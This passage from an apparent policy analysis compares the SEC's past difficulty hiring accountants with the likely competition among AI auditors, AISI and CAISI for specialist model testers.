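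The SEC had similar trouble hiring accountants. After the scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress tightened the rules on company accounts and gave the SEC money to hire more accountants, just as companies and their auditors needed more of them. By 2004 the SEC could pay a senior accountant more than $186,000, but it still struggled to fill its posts.

The effect on AI testers will depend on what the auditors do. If they mainly check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, they will need people who understand management and compliance, and few virologists. If they test the models for dangerous abilities, they will want the same people AISI and CAISI are trying to hire. One auditor could use the same specialists at several companies, which would reduce the total number needed, and could sell some of their time to the government. But the companies have less than a month to find auditors,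 so they will probably turn first to organizations that already have experienced testers. CAISI might then find that a nonprofit it wants to use for its next test has no staff available.
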